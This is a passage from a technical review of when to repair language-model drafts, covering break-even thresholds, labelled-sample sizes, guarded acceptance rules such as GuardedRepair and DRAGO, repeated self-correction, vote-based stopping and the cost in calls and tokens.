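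Zhang describes a way to use fewer labels. The method splits the training drafts into parts and scores each part with a predictor fitted on the others, so no draft influences its own score. These scores determine the threshold. Zhang's program then refits the predictor on all the training drafts and applies the same threshold to a separate test set. In 10 of 82 combinations of model and task, the policy chosen in advance still did worse than leaving every draft alone, although Zhang can't confirm that all the recorded results came from this version of the program.

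### How many labelled drafts to collect

A team has to count the wrong and correct drafts in its sample separately, because the correction rate depends only on the wrong drafts and the damage rate only on the correct ones. Chen and colleagues set a minimum of 60 of each.

For samples this small, the usual error bars are too narrow. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson for right-or-wrong data. If a share p of n drafts changes, the 95% Wilson interval is

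(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If repair breaks 6 of 60 correct drafts, p is 0.10. The middle of the interval is (0.100 + 0.032)/1.064, or 0.124, and it extends 0.077 either way, so the true damage rate could plausibly be between 4.7% and 20.1%.

The table repeats the calculation for larger samples with an observed correction rate of 30% and damage rate of 10%. The last column combines the uncertainty in both rates using a standard approximation for a ratio.

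| Wrong drafts and correct drafts (number of each) | Correction rate | Damage rate | Break-even chance of error (estimate 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19.9–42.5% | 4.7–20.1% | 12–44% |
| 200 | 24.1–36.7% | 6.6–14.9% | 17–35% |
| 1,000 | 27.2–32.9% | 8.3–12.0% | 21–29% |

Sixty wrong and sixty correct drafts are enough to tell whether the repair step is promising, but not to place a threshold. About 200 of each is a reasonable minimum. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the damage rate, because repair breaks only about 20 of the 200 correct drafts. But correct drafts are usually easy to find. A random sample of 1,000 drafts at 80% accuracy contains 200 wrong and 800 correct ones, which narrows the range for the break-even point to 20–31%. At 95% accuracy, finding 200 wrong drafts requires labelling about 4,000.

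The threshold doesn't have to be exact, because repairing a draft close to the break-even point gains or loses little. The expected gain from repairing a draft is (r + d) times the difference between its chance of error and m*. With these rates, making the wrong choice about a draft whose chance of error is 10 percentage points from m* loses 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.04 of a correct answer, on average.

Small samples are more dangerous when they seem to show that repair is harmless. If repair breaks none of 60 correct drafts, the usual error bar has zero width, but the Wilson interval for the damage rate still extends to 6.0%. When 95% of drafts are correct, revising everything must lower accuracy if repair breaks more than one in 19 correct drafts (about 5.3%), so this sample can't rule out that outcome.

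One answer can contain several requirements, which tend to succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignored such clustering were badly wrong. A cautious approach is to use the number of questions, rather than requirements, as the sample size.

### When the mix of questions changes

The break-even formula doesn't include draft accuracy, so m* doesn't change if only the share of wrong drafts changes. It does change if answers to the new questions are easier or harder to repair.

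On CAR's figures, a pipeline that handled equal numbers of FinRank and FinQA questions and averaged their rates would set its threshold at 0.456. Repair is worthwhile from 0.401 on FinRank and from 0.543 on FinQA, so this threshold is too high for FinRank and too low for FinQA. If the pipeline kept it and later received only FinQA questions, it would repair many drafts that it should leave alone.

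Reitich tested the effect of a changing mix of problems in the arithmetic experiment where Llama 3.2's solutions helped Mistral. The problems covered five levels of nesting. Reitich estimated the correction and damage rates from two batches, then used them to predict Mistral's final accuracy on a third batch in two ways: with one pair of rates for all the problems, and with a separate pair for each level.

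When all five levels were equally common, the two methods had similar average errors, 0.78 points with pooled rates and 0.84 with separate rates. Reitich then reweighted the third batch so that only one level counted at a time. The average error rose to 7.1 points with pooled rates but only to 3.8 with separate rates. In the original mix, the pooled rates were too optimistic for some levels and too pessimistic for others, and these errors cancelled out. A threshold based on pooled rates can therefore pass a test on the original mix but fail on a new one.

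Separate rates require groups that respond differently to repair, which can be hard to find. For GSM8K, Reitich tried six features of the question text. Changing the mix of short and long questions moved the predicted accuracy by only about half a point, less than the random variation within each group. The number of sentences worked best, and the results suggested leaving questions with six or more sentences unrevised. But Reitich picked that feature after comparing all six on the same data, so the rule still needs to be tested on new data.

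Splitting the data also leaves fewer drafts in each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by arranging groups in a hierarchy. It covers systems that decline to answer when uncertain rather than repair the answer, but these also depend on a threshold. Groups with fewer than 30 labelled examples get no threshold of their own. The system starts with the group that matches the question's subject and difficulty, and tries a broader group if that one has no threshold or the model isn't confident enough to meet it.

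With a single threshold, a moderate change in the mix pushed the error rate over its limit in up to 47% of trials. The hierarchy eliminated these violations for two of three models on a set of science questions, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. In a repair pipeline, thresholds this cautious would probably block many useful repairs as well as harmful ones.

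### When the predictor stops working

A change of task can also make the predictor's scores misleading. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied models that give each answer a probability of being correct. A model can still rank answers well on a new task while its probabilities are too high or too low, so a fixed threshold triggers too few repairs or too many. Comparing accuracy on the old and new tasks was a poor way to detect this calibration failure, since the difference in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with it and the confidence interval included zero.

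Adjusting the probabilities with 16 labelled answers from the new task gave a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for an adjustment fitted on the old task. Sixteen labels are far too few to measure r and d again, so the adjustment corrects the scores but not the break-even point.

A signal that predicts errors may carry over to a new task even when a signal that predicts useful repairs doesn't. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations for one task and tested them on another. The tasks were answering trivia questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A probe for the model's verdict on its own answer transferred well from the sentence task to trivia, with an AUROC of 0.934, but poorly in the other direction, at 0.587. Among wrong answers that the model changed, probes for whether the change would succeed were close to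 chance in both directions, at 0.547 and 0.477.

Replacing the model behind the predictor also requires a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models as gates for a system that decides when to offer users a hint. The score threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a gate's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 28 points.

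## Limiting what a repair may change and when to stop

Even a well-placed threshold sends some correct drafts to repair. In the earlier example with 95% draft accuracy, repairs broke 14.25 answers per thousand on average and fixed only 10.5. A pipeline can protect correct drafts by limiting what the repair may change. CAR, for example, allows only additions and short replacements. A pipeline can also use a strict acceptance rule that keeps the draft unless there is good evidence for the change.

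Such a rule doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose it lets through two thirds of the fixes and one tenth of the breakages. The example pipeline then fixes 7 answers per thousand and breaks 1.4, a net gain of almost six answers instead of a loss of nearly four. The rule discards a third of the fixes, but when 19 in 20 drafts are correct, it prevents more breakages than it discards fixes. If only 20% of the drafts were correct, the same gate without the rule would lead to 168 fixes and 3 breakages per thousand, and adding the rule would discard 56 of those fixes to prevent 2.7 breakages.

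### Keeping the draft by default

GuardedRepair is a pipeline for maths word problems that delivers the draft unless a repair passes a series of tests. Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, describes how it works:

1. Fixed rules diagnose the draft without calling a model. They recalculate its equations, look for numbers from the question that it leaves out, and compare how the question and the draft use each quantity. If the question mentions three bags of four sweets each and the draft uses only the four, the rules report a missing multiplication.
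2. The gate opens if the draft is empty, contains an arithmetic error or a contradiction, raises a high-risk warning, or scores too low for consistency.
3. A stronger model writes up to three candidates, each from a different prompt. The first prompt passes on the diagnosis as a hint. The second asks for concise arithmetic and tells the model to keep the original answer if it is defensible. The third asks for a new solution in at most four steps and treats the draft only as a warning.
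4. Each candidate has to change the final answer, state it exactly once, avoid high-risk warnings and derive it in a calculation. The line "276/12 = 23" supports an answer of 23, but "Time saved = 64" may only repeat a number from the question.
5. The first candidate that passes replaces the draft. If none passes, the draft stands.

Because a candidate with an unchanged answer always fails, the system never swaps a correct draft for a reworded version of itself.

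Xia tested GuardedRepair on 1,319 GSM8K questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the drafts and got 1,261 right, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the repairs.

| Policy | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver every draft | 0 | 0 | 95.60% |
| Stronger model solves every question again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Stronger model solves only the flagged questions again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
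| Three new solutions per flagged question, with the guards | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| GuardedRepair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

The gate flagged 43 of the 58 wrong drafts but also 465 of the 1,261 correct ones, so it was only twice as likely to flag a wrong draft as a correct one. Because so many drafts were correct to begin with, most of the flagged ones were too, and the pipeline depended heavily on what happened to them next.

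Solving every question again broke 47 correct answers and lowered accuracy, even though the second model was stronger. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, though. Only seven correct answers broke when the model re-solved just the flagged questions, so if it behaved the same way in both runs, it failed about three times as often on correct drafts that had raised no warning as on flagged ones. Hard questions wouldn't explain that pattern. Repair calls were limited to 768 tokens, and if the re-solving runs had the same limit, it may have cut some solutions short.

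The fairest comparison for GuardedRepair is the policy in the fourth row, which used the same model, number of calls and guards, but left the draft and the diagnosis out of the prompt. It fixed 12 answers and broke 3. GuardedRepair's lead over this policy is less certain than it looks in the table, because its results varied when Xia ran it three more times on the same drafts. Those runs fixed 19, 13 and 12 answers and broke 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The weakest run reached 96.36%, almost the same as the comparison policy's 96.29%.

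The same variation makes it hard to tell which guard matters most. Without the requirement for a supporting calculation, the system fixed 15 answers and broke 2, which is within the range of the reruns. But all four runs improved on the drafts and broke far fewer than 47 answers.

GuardedRepair also broke some answers when Xia used weaker drafts. These came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly in samples of 1,000 from ASDiv, another collection of word problems. In the main sample, GuardedRepair fixed 92 answers and broke none. In three more samples, it fixed 87 to 104 answers per sample and broke 2, 4 and 6.

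The guards also rejected good repairs. On GSM8K, 25 of the 58 wrong drafts had at least one correct candidate, and the guards rejected the correct candidates for eight of them. On ASDiv they did so for 38 of 130. In one GSM8K problem about a daily calorie deficit, the draft's answer was 31. A candidate multiplied 30 by 3,500, divided by 200 and got the correct 525, but the guards rejected it because of a leftover warning about mismatched quantities.

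A leftover warning also kept a correct answer of $803 to an interest problem from being replaced by $760.42, which came from a different reading of the interest terms. Xia checked 50 of the warnings by hand and judged 44 harmless. Loosening the guards doesn't seem to help, since a more permissive version accepted two more repairs without fixing any more drafts. More precise warnings would probably help more.

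### Accepting a rewrite only if it has fewer faults

Another kind of acceptance rule is to run the same checks on the draft and the repair, and keep the repair only if it does better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes DRAGO, a system built on this principle. DRAGO is for tasks where a language model translates a problem into a formal specification and a solver works out the answer from it. The problems are logic puzzles, constraint problems such as scheduling, and planning problems.

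A specification can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem. In a sample of 1,495 wrong specifications, 82% ran normally, so error messages from the solver would have missed them. DRAGO applies fixed checks that need neither a model nor the correct answer. These test whether the specification uses the permitted vocabulary, whether its requirements contradict each other, and whether the number of objects matches the problem text. Each serious finding adds to a total weight. Clues based only on wording add nothing, so they can't start a repair by themselves.

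If the weight is zero, DRAGO delivers the specification. Otherwise the model receives the findings and writes a new version, which the system runs and checks in the same way. The new version replaces the old one only if it is well formed, its weight is strictly lower, and it passes further checks for harmful changes.

A bus-scheduling problem shows why the content of a finding matters. The model's specification required a shift to cover each work item from 1 to 24, but the data numbered the items from 0 to 23, with 0 as a placeholder. The solver's output showed only that no solution existed. When the model reviewed its own specification, it misidentified the placeholder as the error, and its repair also failed. DRAGO removed blocks of requirements in turn and found that the problem became solvable without the coverage rule. Given that finding and the range of the data, the model corrected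 the rule, and the solver found a valid schedule.

The easiest way to remove a contradiction is to delete one of the requirements, which would lower the weight but make the specification worse. DRAGO has rules against this. In planning problems, for example, a rewrite may not reduce the number of goals, and it may change the number of objects only to bring it closer to a number given in the problem text.

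Vaccarino and colleagues compared DRAGO with repair guided by the model's own critique. In the logic and planning tests, DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 initially correct specifications (1.3%), while self-critique broke 1,006 of 8,559 (11.8%). These counts exclude the constraint problems because those runs didn't record whether the first version was correct. Averaged over all five benchmarks and four models, accuracy with DRAGO was 12.9 points higher than with no revision and 8.7 points higher than with self-critique.

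The gate can't account for most of that low damage rate. In the logic tests with two Claude models, DRAGO's checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications but also 42.6% of the correct ones. The acceptance rule then rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have made a correct answer wrong. On ProverQA-hard, a set of difficult logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 77.1% with no revision, 77.0% when DRAGO accepted every rewrite, and 89.4% with the acceptance rule.

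Adding the same rule to repair guided by self-critique raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. An acceptance rule can only choose between the draft and the available repairs, so it does little when the repairs are poor. On logic puzzles, when a rewrite changes the verdict from "uncertain" to true or false, DRAGO also usually requires a new specification, written from scratch, to give the same verdict. Part of the gain on these puzzles may come from this extra check rather than from the falling weight.

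The acceptance rule led to lower accuracy than accepting every rewrite in one case, where there were few correct specifications to protect. On Text2Zinc, a set of constraint problems, 12% of Qwen3-Coder's first specifications were correct. DRAGO raised this to 19.8%, while accepting every rewrite raised it to 23.1%.

### Why the loop ends and what acceptance leaves open

DRAGO can't alternate endlessly between two versions of a specification. Each accepted version has a strictly lower weight than the one before, and a given specification always gets the same weight because the checks are deterministic. Returning to an earlier version would require the weight to rise. If each finding counts as one, a specification that starts with three findings can go through at most three accepted rewrites.

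If the rule also accepted rewrites with equal weight, two versions with one fault each could replace each other forever. If a model assigned the weight, it might give the same text different scores, and the guarantee would no longer hold. DRAGO also stops at the first rejected rewrite, and its experiments allowed only one round of repair.

A lower weight still doesn't prove that the specification is right. In one logic problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must be the sixth, an ocellated turkey. The model's specification included the rule that each of the six types is a wild turkey, but not the rule that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six. The solver could not settle the question, so the system answered "uncertain". The missing rule left nothing false in the specification, so no check fired. Vaccarino and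 colleagues describe this as DRAGO's main blind spot.

### Filtering program repairs at Google

In industrial program repair, rejecting a change also saves a developer from reviewing it. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested two filters around an AI agent that fixes bugs in Google's code. The existing code corresponds to the draft. Every bug in the study is known to need a code change, so the filters mainly save developers' time.

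The first filter acts before the repair. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicts from the bug report alone whether the agent will succeed, and the system skips the bug if the predicted chance of success is below 50%. The second filter acts on the finished patch. Once the patched code builds and passes related tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the bug report and the original files to describe what a correct fix should do. A second call compares the patch with this description and gives a verdict and a confidence score.

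Cambronero and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of 174 human-reported bugs and judged the patches with tests the agent never saw. The success rate in the table is the average chance that a patch for one of the remaining bugs works.

| Filters | Bugs with a patch to review | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Skip bugs, then accept patches with a positive verdict | 33 | 29% |
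| Skip bugs, then accept the top quarter of patches by score | 25 | 35% |
| Skip bugs, then accept the top tenth of patches by score | 12 | 53% |

The strictest combination of filters gives developers patches for only 12 bugs, and about half of those patches work. The agent fixed about 47 of the bugs at least once in 20 attempts, but the published rates imply that the first filter kept only 17 of those. Used alone, the strictest patch filter raised the success rate of the patches developers saw to 29%, but it cut the share of attempts that both worked and reached a developer by 7 percentage points, from about 11%.

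This tradeoff may suit a team with few reviewers, but it would be a poor choice where a test can easily confirm each fix. For bugs that came with a test reproducing the fault, showing a developer four patches that passed the test gave a 74% chance that at least one was acceptable, a better result than filtering the patches further. The filter was more useful for 198 null-pointer crashes, where the reports often had a stack trace but no test. It raised the rate of acceptable patches for those crashes from 38% to 62%.

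The second filter approved one bad patch. The bug report called for numbers to appear without a decimal point in one particular case, but the agent changed the format everywhere. The description of a correct fix also left out the restriction to that case, so the patch matched it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written both the patch and the description, which makes a shared misreading more likely.

### Where repeated revision leads

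If one round of repair helps, it is tempting to run another. Suppose a pipeline revises every answer in each round, and the correction and damage rates stay the same. If a share aₜ of answers is correct after round t, the next round keeps a share 1 − d of those and fixes a share r of the rest:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − d) + (1 − aₜ)r

The change in accuracy is therefore r − (r + d)aₜ. It is zero when

a* = r/(r + d)

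This is the same as the break-even probability for repairing a single draft. Accuracy rises when it is below this level and falls when it is above. Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − r − d, so after t rounds

aₜ = a* + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(a₀ − a*)

With a correction rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, a* is 0.30/0.40, or 75%, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to a*.

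| Draft accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 95% | 87.0% | 82.2% | 79.3% | 76.6% |

Systems that start at 80% and 95% accuracy both drift down towards 75%, so the advantage of a better first draft gradually disappears. Even at 75%, each round still fixes 75 answers per thousand and breaks another 75.

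With a gate, long-run accuracy becomes tr/(tr + ud), where t is the detection rate and u is the false-alarm rate. For the example gate, this is about 93%, which is also the level above which a single gated round stops improving accuracy. The calculation assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent from round to round, which is optimistic because a check that misses an error once will often miss it again.

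Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula, using the share of correct answers that stay correct after a round instead of the damage rate. For eight models and eight datasets, they measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predicted curves were close to the measured ones. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same level. They call that level an upper bound, which it is only for a system that starts below it.

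If d is zero, a* is 100%. Yang and colleagues approximated this case by using the correct answers to protect drafts that were already right, and accuracy rose towards 100%. That result depends on every wrong answer having some chance of being fixed in each round. In practice, the easy errors are likely to be fixed first, which lowers the correction rate in later rounds.

A test by Wu and colleagues seems to show this effect. In one round on GSM8K, repair fixed 42.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers and broke 2.0% of its correct ones. From a starting accuracy of 74%, the formula predicts about 94% after five rounds, but the measured accuracy was 87.5%. The formula correctly predicted a gain but overstated its size, so a team shouldn't use first-round rates to justify many later rounds.

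### Stopping on the evidence of noisy votes

A pipeline can decide separately for each answer when to stop repairing if it can estimate the chance that the current answer is correct. VRR-Stop, a method from Wu and colleagues, estimates this chance from a verifier's eight separate accept-or-reject votes and repairs the answer only if the estimate is below r/(r + d).

To allow for the verifier's mistakes, VRR-Stop uses Bayes' rule, which weighs how likely the votes would be for a correct answer against how likely they would be for a wrong one. If the verifier accepts correct answers with probability A and wrong ones with probability W, then s acceptances out of eight change the odds that the answer is correct as follows:

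new odds = old odds × (A/W)ˢ × ((1 − A)/(1 − W))⁸⁻ˢ

In one test by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the first answers were correct, and checks accepted 82.3% of correct answers and 36.4% of wrong ones. If four of eight checks accept an answer, the chance that it is correct falls from 70% to about 27%. If five accept it, the chance rises to about 75%. Repair fixed 32.0% of wrong answers and broke 78.6% of correct ones, so it improves expected accuracy only when an answer's chance of being correct is below 28.9%. An answer accepted by four checks is therefore repaired, and one accepted by five is delivered.

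After a repair, the method updates its estimate of the chance that the answer is correct before asking for new votes. An answer with a 27% chance of being correct before the repair has about a 29% chance afterward, because the repair keeps it correct 21.4% of the time if it was right and fixes it 32.0% of the time if it was wrong.

A billing problem from the same test shows how this can go wrong. The first answer, $75, was correct but received four of eight votes. The repair changed it to $40, which was wrong but received six. With the measured rates, the method would send the correct answer to repair and then estimate an 81% chance that the wrong one was right. The method also treats the eight votes as independent, which votes from one model rarely are, so its estimates are probably too close to 0% or 100%.

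Setting up VRR-Stop requires the verifier's two acceptance rates and the repair step's correction and damage rates. Wu and colleagues estimate the acceptance rates without labels, by looking for two groups of answers that receive different numbers of votes. They estimate the correction and damage rates from at most 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after repair.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. For the last three rows, Wu and colleagues deliberately gave the repair model a corrupted copy of the question and gave the verifier the original.

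| Drafting model and conditions | r/(r + d) | No repair | Five rounds for every answer | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal questions | 95.4% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted questions | 28.9% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, corrupted questions | 1.5% | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrupted questions | 5.1% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

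Wu and colleagues emphasise that VRR-Stop beat five fixed rounds by 60.6 points in the second row, where the repair model was given the wrong question. That would happen in few pipelines, and leaving every draft alone would have achieved most of the gain. VRR-Stop's lead over no repair was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. It averaged 0.72 repair rounds per question. Under normal conditions, where repair rarely made answers worse, five fixed rounds did better than VRR-Stop.

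The method failed seriously with the Llama verifier, which accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes carried almost no information. Without labels, the method estimated that the verifier rejected only 7.7% of correct answers, when the true figure was 60.9%. It therefore treated ordinary rejections as strong evidence of an error and kept sending correct answers to a repair step that made 94% of them wrong. Increasing the number of calibration answers from 120 to 300 made the estimate worse. Before using a method like this, a team should check on labelled answers that correct ones get more votes than wrong ones.

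For verifiers that fail this check, Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, an acceptance rule that needs no estimated rates. It keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one receives at least five more votes out of eight. A draft with four or more votes is therefore never replaced, since a repair would need at least nine. In the Llama test, this restored accuracy to 79.3%, just below the 80.3% for no repair. Wu and colleagues chose the five-vote margin by trying several values on the same test runs, so it may work less well elsewhere. Because the rule is cautious, it also scored 6.5 points lower than five fixed rounds under normal conditions.

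### Stopping on the pattern of confidence

CoRefine, described in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026), decides whether to continue based on the model's confidence, without using a verifier. The researchers designed it for competition maths, where a single solution can run to thousands of tokens. The system records the model's confidence at every token and averages these values into 16 numbers. A small neural network, the controller, uses them to choose one of three actions: halt and deliver the answer, have the model re-examine its reasoning, or have it try a different approach. If the system continues, the next prompt includes a short summary of earlier attempts.

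The controller uses the whole record because confidence at any one point can mislead. For both DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-32B, confidence started slightly higher in wrong solutions than in correct ones, but was clearly higher in correct solutions towards the end. The pattern also differed between the two models, so Jin and colleagues trained a separate controller for each on thousands of solutions marked right or wrong. They trained each controller to halt on correct solutions. For wrong solutions, the training label depended on which action later led to a correct answer, or on a rule of thumb if there was no later attempt.

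CoRefine used an average of about 2.7 attempts per problem, with a limit of 20. On HMMT25, the hardest of four problem sets, DeepSeek-8B scored 58.0% with a single attempt, 72.6% with a majority vote over 20 attempts, and 81.3% with CoRefine. On BRUMO25, however, the majority vote scored higher than CoRefine, 91.3% to 86.7%. Each set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, although the scores are averages over five runs.

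Jin and colleagues also measured how often the controller was right to stop, using CoRefine Tree, a version that starts with several attempts and can follow up each one in more than one way. For 94 of 120 problems, at least half of the controller's decisions were to halt, and 87 of those 94 final answers (92.6%) were correct. Halting was least reliable on HMMT25 (80%), the set where the model made the most mistakes. The controller's training data included 30% of the problems from the same four competitions. The paper reserves the rest for evaluation, but the 120 problems appear to be the complete sets, which could make the halting decisions look more reliable than they would be on new problems.

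CoRefine's controller sometimes sends a correct answer back for another attempt. Jin and colleagues describe this as harmless, but it is harmless only if the model finds the correct answer again, because the basic version of CoRefine always delivers its latest answer and has no rule for returning to an earlier one.

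## Counting the cost in calls, tokens and waiting time

A selective pipeline drafts and checks an answer to every question but repairs only a share q of the drafts, so its average cost per question is

average cost = draft + check + q × repair

Always revising costs draft + repair. Selective repair is therefore cheaper than one constant revision pass only if

check < (1 − q) × repair

The right side is the repair work the gate avoids. Both sides can be measured in seconds, tokens or money, as long as they use the same unit.

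Suppose a draft takes 4 seconds, a check 1 and a repair 5, and the gate sends 26% of drafts to repair, as in the earlier example with 80% draft accuracy. The average time per question is 4 + 1 + 0.26 × 5, or 6.3 seconds, compared with 9 for revising every draft without a check. The check could take up to 3.7 seconds before selective repair stopped saving time. Selective repair takes 2.3 seconds longer per question than never revising, and in that example it gained 30 correct answers per thousand questions, so each additional correct answer takes about 77 seconds of extra processing.

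### Average and worst-case delay

The average wait is 6.3 seconds, but about three quarters of the answers arrive after 5 seconds and the flagged quarter arrive after 10. Flagged answers take a second longer than they would if every answer were revised, because the repair can't start until the check has finished.

For a job that runs overnight, only the average time matters. With selective repair, a service that promises 95% of its answers within a time limit has to allow 10 seconds, because more than 5% of the questions go through repair. If it revised every answer, it could promise 9 seconds.

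Running several checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Checks of 1, 2 and 3 seconds take 6 seconds in sequence and 3 in parallel, but use 6 seconds of processing either way. Running them one at a time, fastest first, and stopping once the result is clear saves computation, but a draft that needs all three checks takes 6 seconds instead of 3.

Some checks don't need the draft. The program in the yogurt example works from the question alone, so it can run while the model is still writing. In the timing example, the 1-second check would then add no waiting time. Unflagged answers would arrive after 4 seconds and flagged ones after 9, for an average of 5.3 seconds.

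A pipeline can also start the repair alongside the check and cancel it if the draft passes. This cuts the longest wait from 10 seconds to 9, but wastes a second of repair work on 74% of questions. The early repair also can't use anything the check finds, which is a serious loss when the check supplies a reference value, as the database did in the chemistry study.

### Input tokens and failed attempts

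In a repair call, the model usually has to read the question, the evidence and the draft again. CAR, the system for financial questions in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, used an average of 5,343 tokens per question after the draft. The model could write at most 256 tokens in the probe that checks the draft and 384 in the repair. Since 54.1% of drafts were repaired, output averaged at most 464 tokens per question, and at least 91% of the total was input.

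Most of CAR's tokens are input, so counting only what the model writes would miss them. But input tokens are usually cheaper and faster to process than output tokens, so the total token count overstates the delay. Some servers can reuse their work on text that two prompts share, but generally only if the shared text comes first. CAR's prompts start with different instructions, so a team would have to move the evidence to the top to get this saving.

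Failed attempts can add even more calls. Xia's GuardedRepair flagged 38.5% of its GSM8K drafts but averaged 1.14 repair calls per question, because it requests up to three candidates for each flagged draft and stops early only if one passes its tests. It made 1,498 calls to the stronger model in total, 14% more than it would take to solve all 1,319 questions again once.

If each repair takes n calls on average, the condition for beating a single revision pass becomes

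check < (1 − nq) × repair

If each repair takes three calls, the pipeline saves calls only when the gate fires on fewer than a third of drafts, even if the check itself adds no calls.

False alarms accounted for most of GuardedRepair's calls. In the main run, it flagged 465 correct drafts and replaced none of them, so each must have used all three attempts. That comes to 1,395 calls, or 93% of the total. The system accepted a repair for only 20 of the 508 flagged drafts, and the run averaged 88 calls for each of its 17 fixes. A more precise gate would have saved far more computation than a shorter repair prompt. The actual number of calls may be slightly higher, since a badly formatted candidate can trigger a retry that the count of attempts doesn't seem to include.

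### Reported costs side by side

A fair comparison of systems counts every model call after the first draft. ESV, the method from Agrawal and colleagues that chooses among four sampled answers, makes three extra calls before its gate can compare them.

| System and questions | Share of questions sent past the gate | Extra calls per question | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verification pass, financial | No gate | 1.00 | 3,417 |
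| CAR, financial | 54.1% | 1.54 | 5,343 |
| Three reviews and a vote, financial | No gate | 3.00 | 10,467 |
| RARR, financial | Edits only where evidence disagrees | 3.58 | 8,240 |
| Chain-of-Verification, financial | No gate | 4.00 | 11,960 |
| GuardedRepair, GSM8K | 38.5% | 1.14 | Up to 768 output tokens per call |
| ESV, GSM8K | 25.9% | 3.26 | Three samples, plus 44% of the four-sample total |
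| ESV, MATH-500 | 61.6% | 3.62 | Three samples, plus 83% of the four-sample total |
| ESV, JEEBench | 89.9% | 3.90 | Three samples, plus 100% of the four-sample total |

CAR used 56% more tokens than a single verification pass, but 35% to 55% fewer than the three methods with more steps. RARR recovered almost the same share of facts as CAR and damaged almost the same share, so CAR's clearest advantage over RARR is that it uses fewer tokens. Counting only calls can be misleading, because RARR made more calls than the three-review method but used 21% fewer tokens.

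ESV's gate saves less on harder questions because the four samples agree less often. On GSM8K, verification with the gate used 44% as many tokens as sampling. Checking every question would have used 168%, which means one structured check took about as many tokens as seven more samples. On JEEBench, the gate skipped only one question in ten. The free-form judge was more accurate and added only 21%, 49% and 69% to the tokens used for sampling on the three benchmarks.

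Even these token counts don't translate directly into money, because ESV's solvers and checker are different models. The checker, gpt-oss-120b, uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Two of the three solvers use more than that, but the checker's hardware still has to hold the whole model.

### When the check is itself a model call

CAR probes every draft with a model call. If the probe and the repair are about the same length, each uses roughly 3,470 tokens, almost the same as the single verification pass. A check that uses as many tokens as a repair can't meet the condition for a saving at any firing rate, because 1 − q is never more than 1. CAR's gate does make 23% fewer calls than probing and repairing every draft, which would take two calls per question. But only better accuracy would justify choosing CAR over a single pass.

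The chest X-ray system is a more extreme case, because its Verifier takes five times as long as a redrawing. Verification and redrawing together average about 3.0 seconds per sentence, and redrawing every sentence would raise that only to 3.5, so the gate saves little time.

Sample agreement has a similar hidden cost for a team that would otherwise draw only one answer.

A model-based check can still save money if it costs much less than the repair, for example because it uses a smaller model or reads the draft without writing anything. If a check cost half as much as a repair and triggered one on 26% of questions, it would save 24% of the cost of a repair per question, compared with repairing every answer. If it triggered a repair on 50% of questions, it would save nothing.

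### Checking claims while the model writes

Ordinary code can make a check cheap enough to run while the model is still writing. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a checker of this kind for symbolic mathematics. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its solution on a graphics processor (GPU). Meanwhile, a program on the computer's main processor (CPU) picks out each equation as the model finishes it.
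2. The program skips definitions and most equations that are conditions to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0.
3. It calculates both sides of each remaining equation, substituting sample values for any variables.
4. If the sides differ, the system interrupts the model and deletes everything after the faulty step. It then adds a short message that gives the two values and proposes redoing the step.
5. The model continues from there, with at most three interruptions per question.

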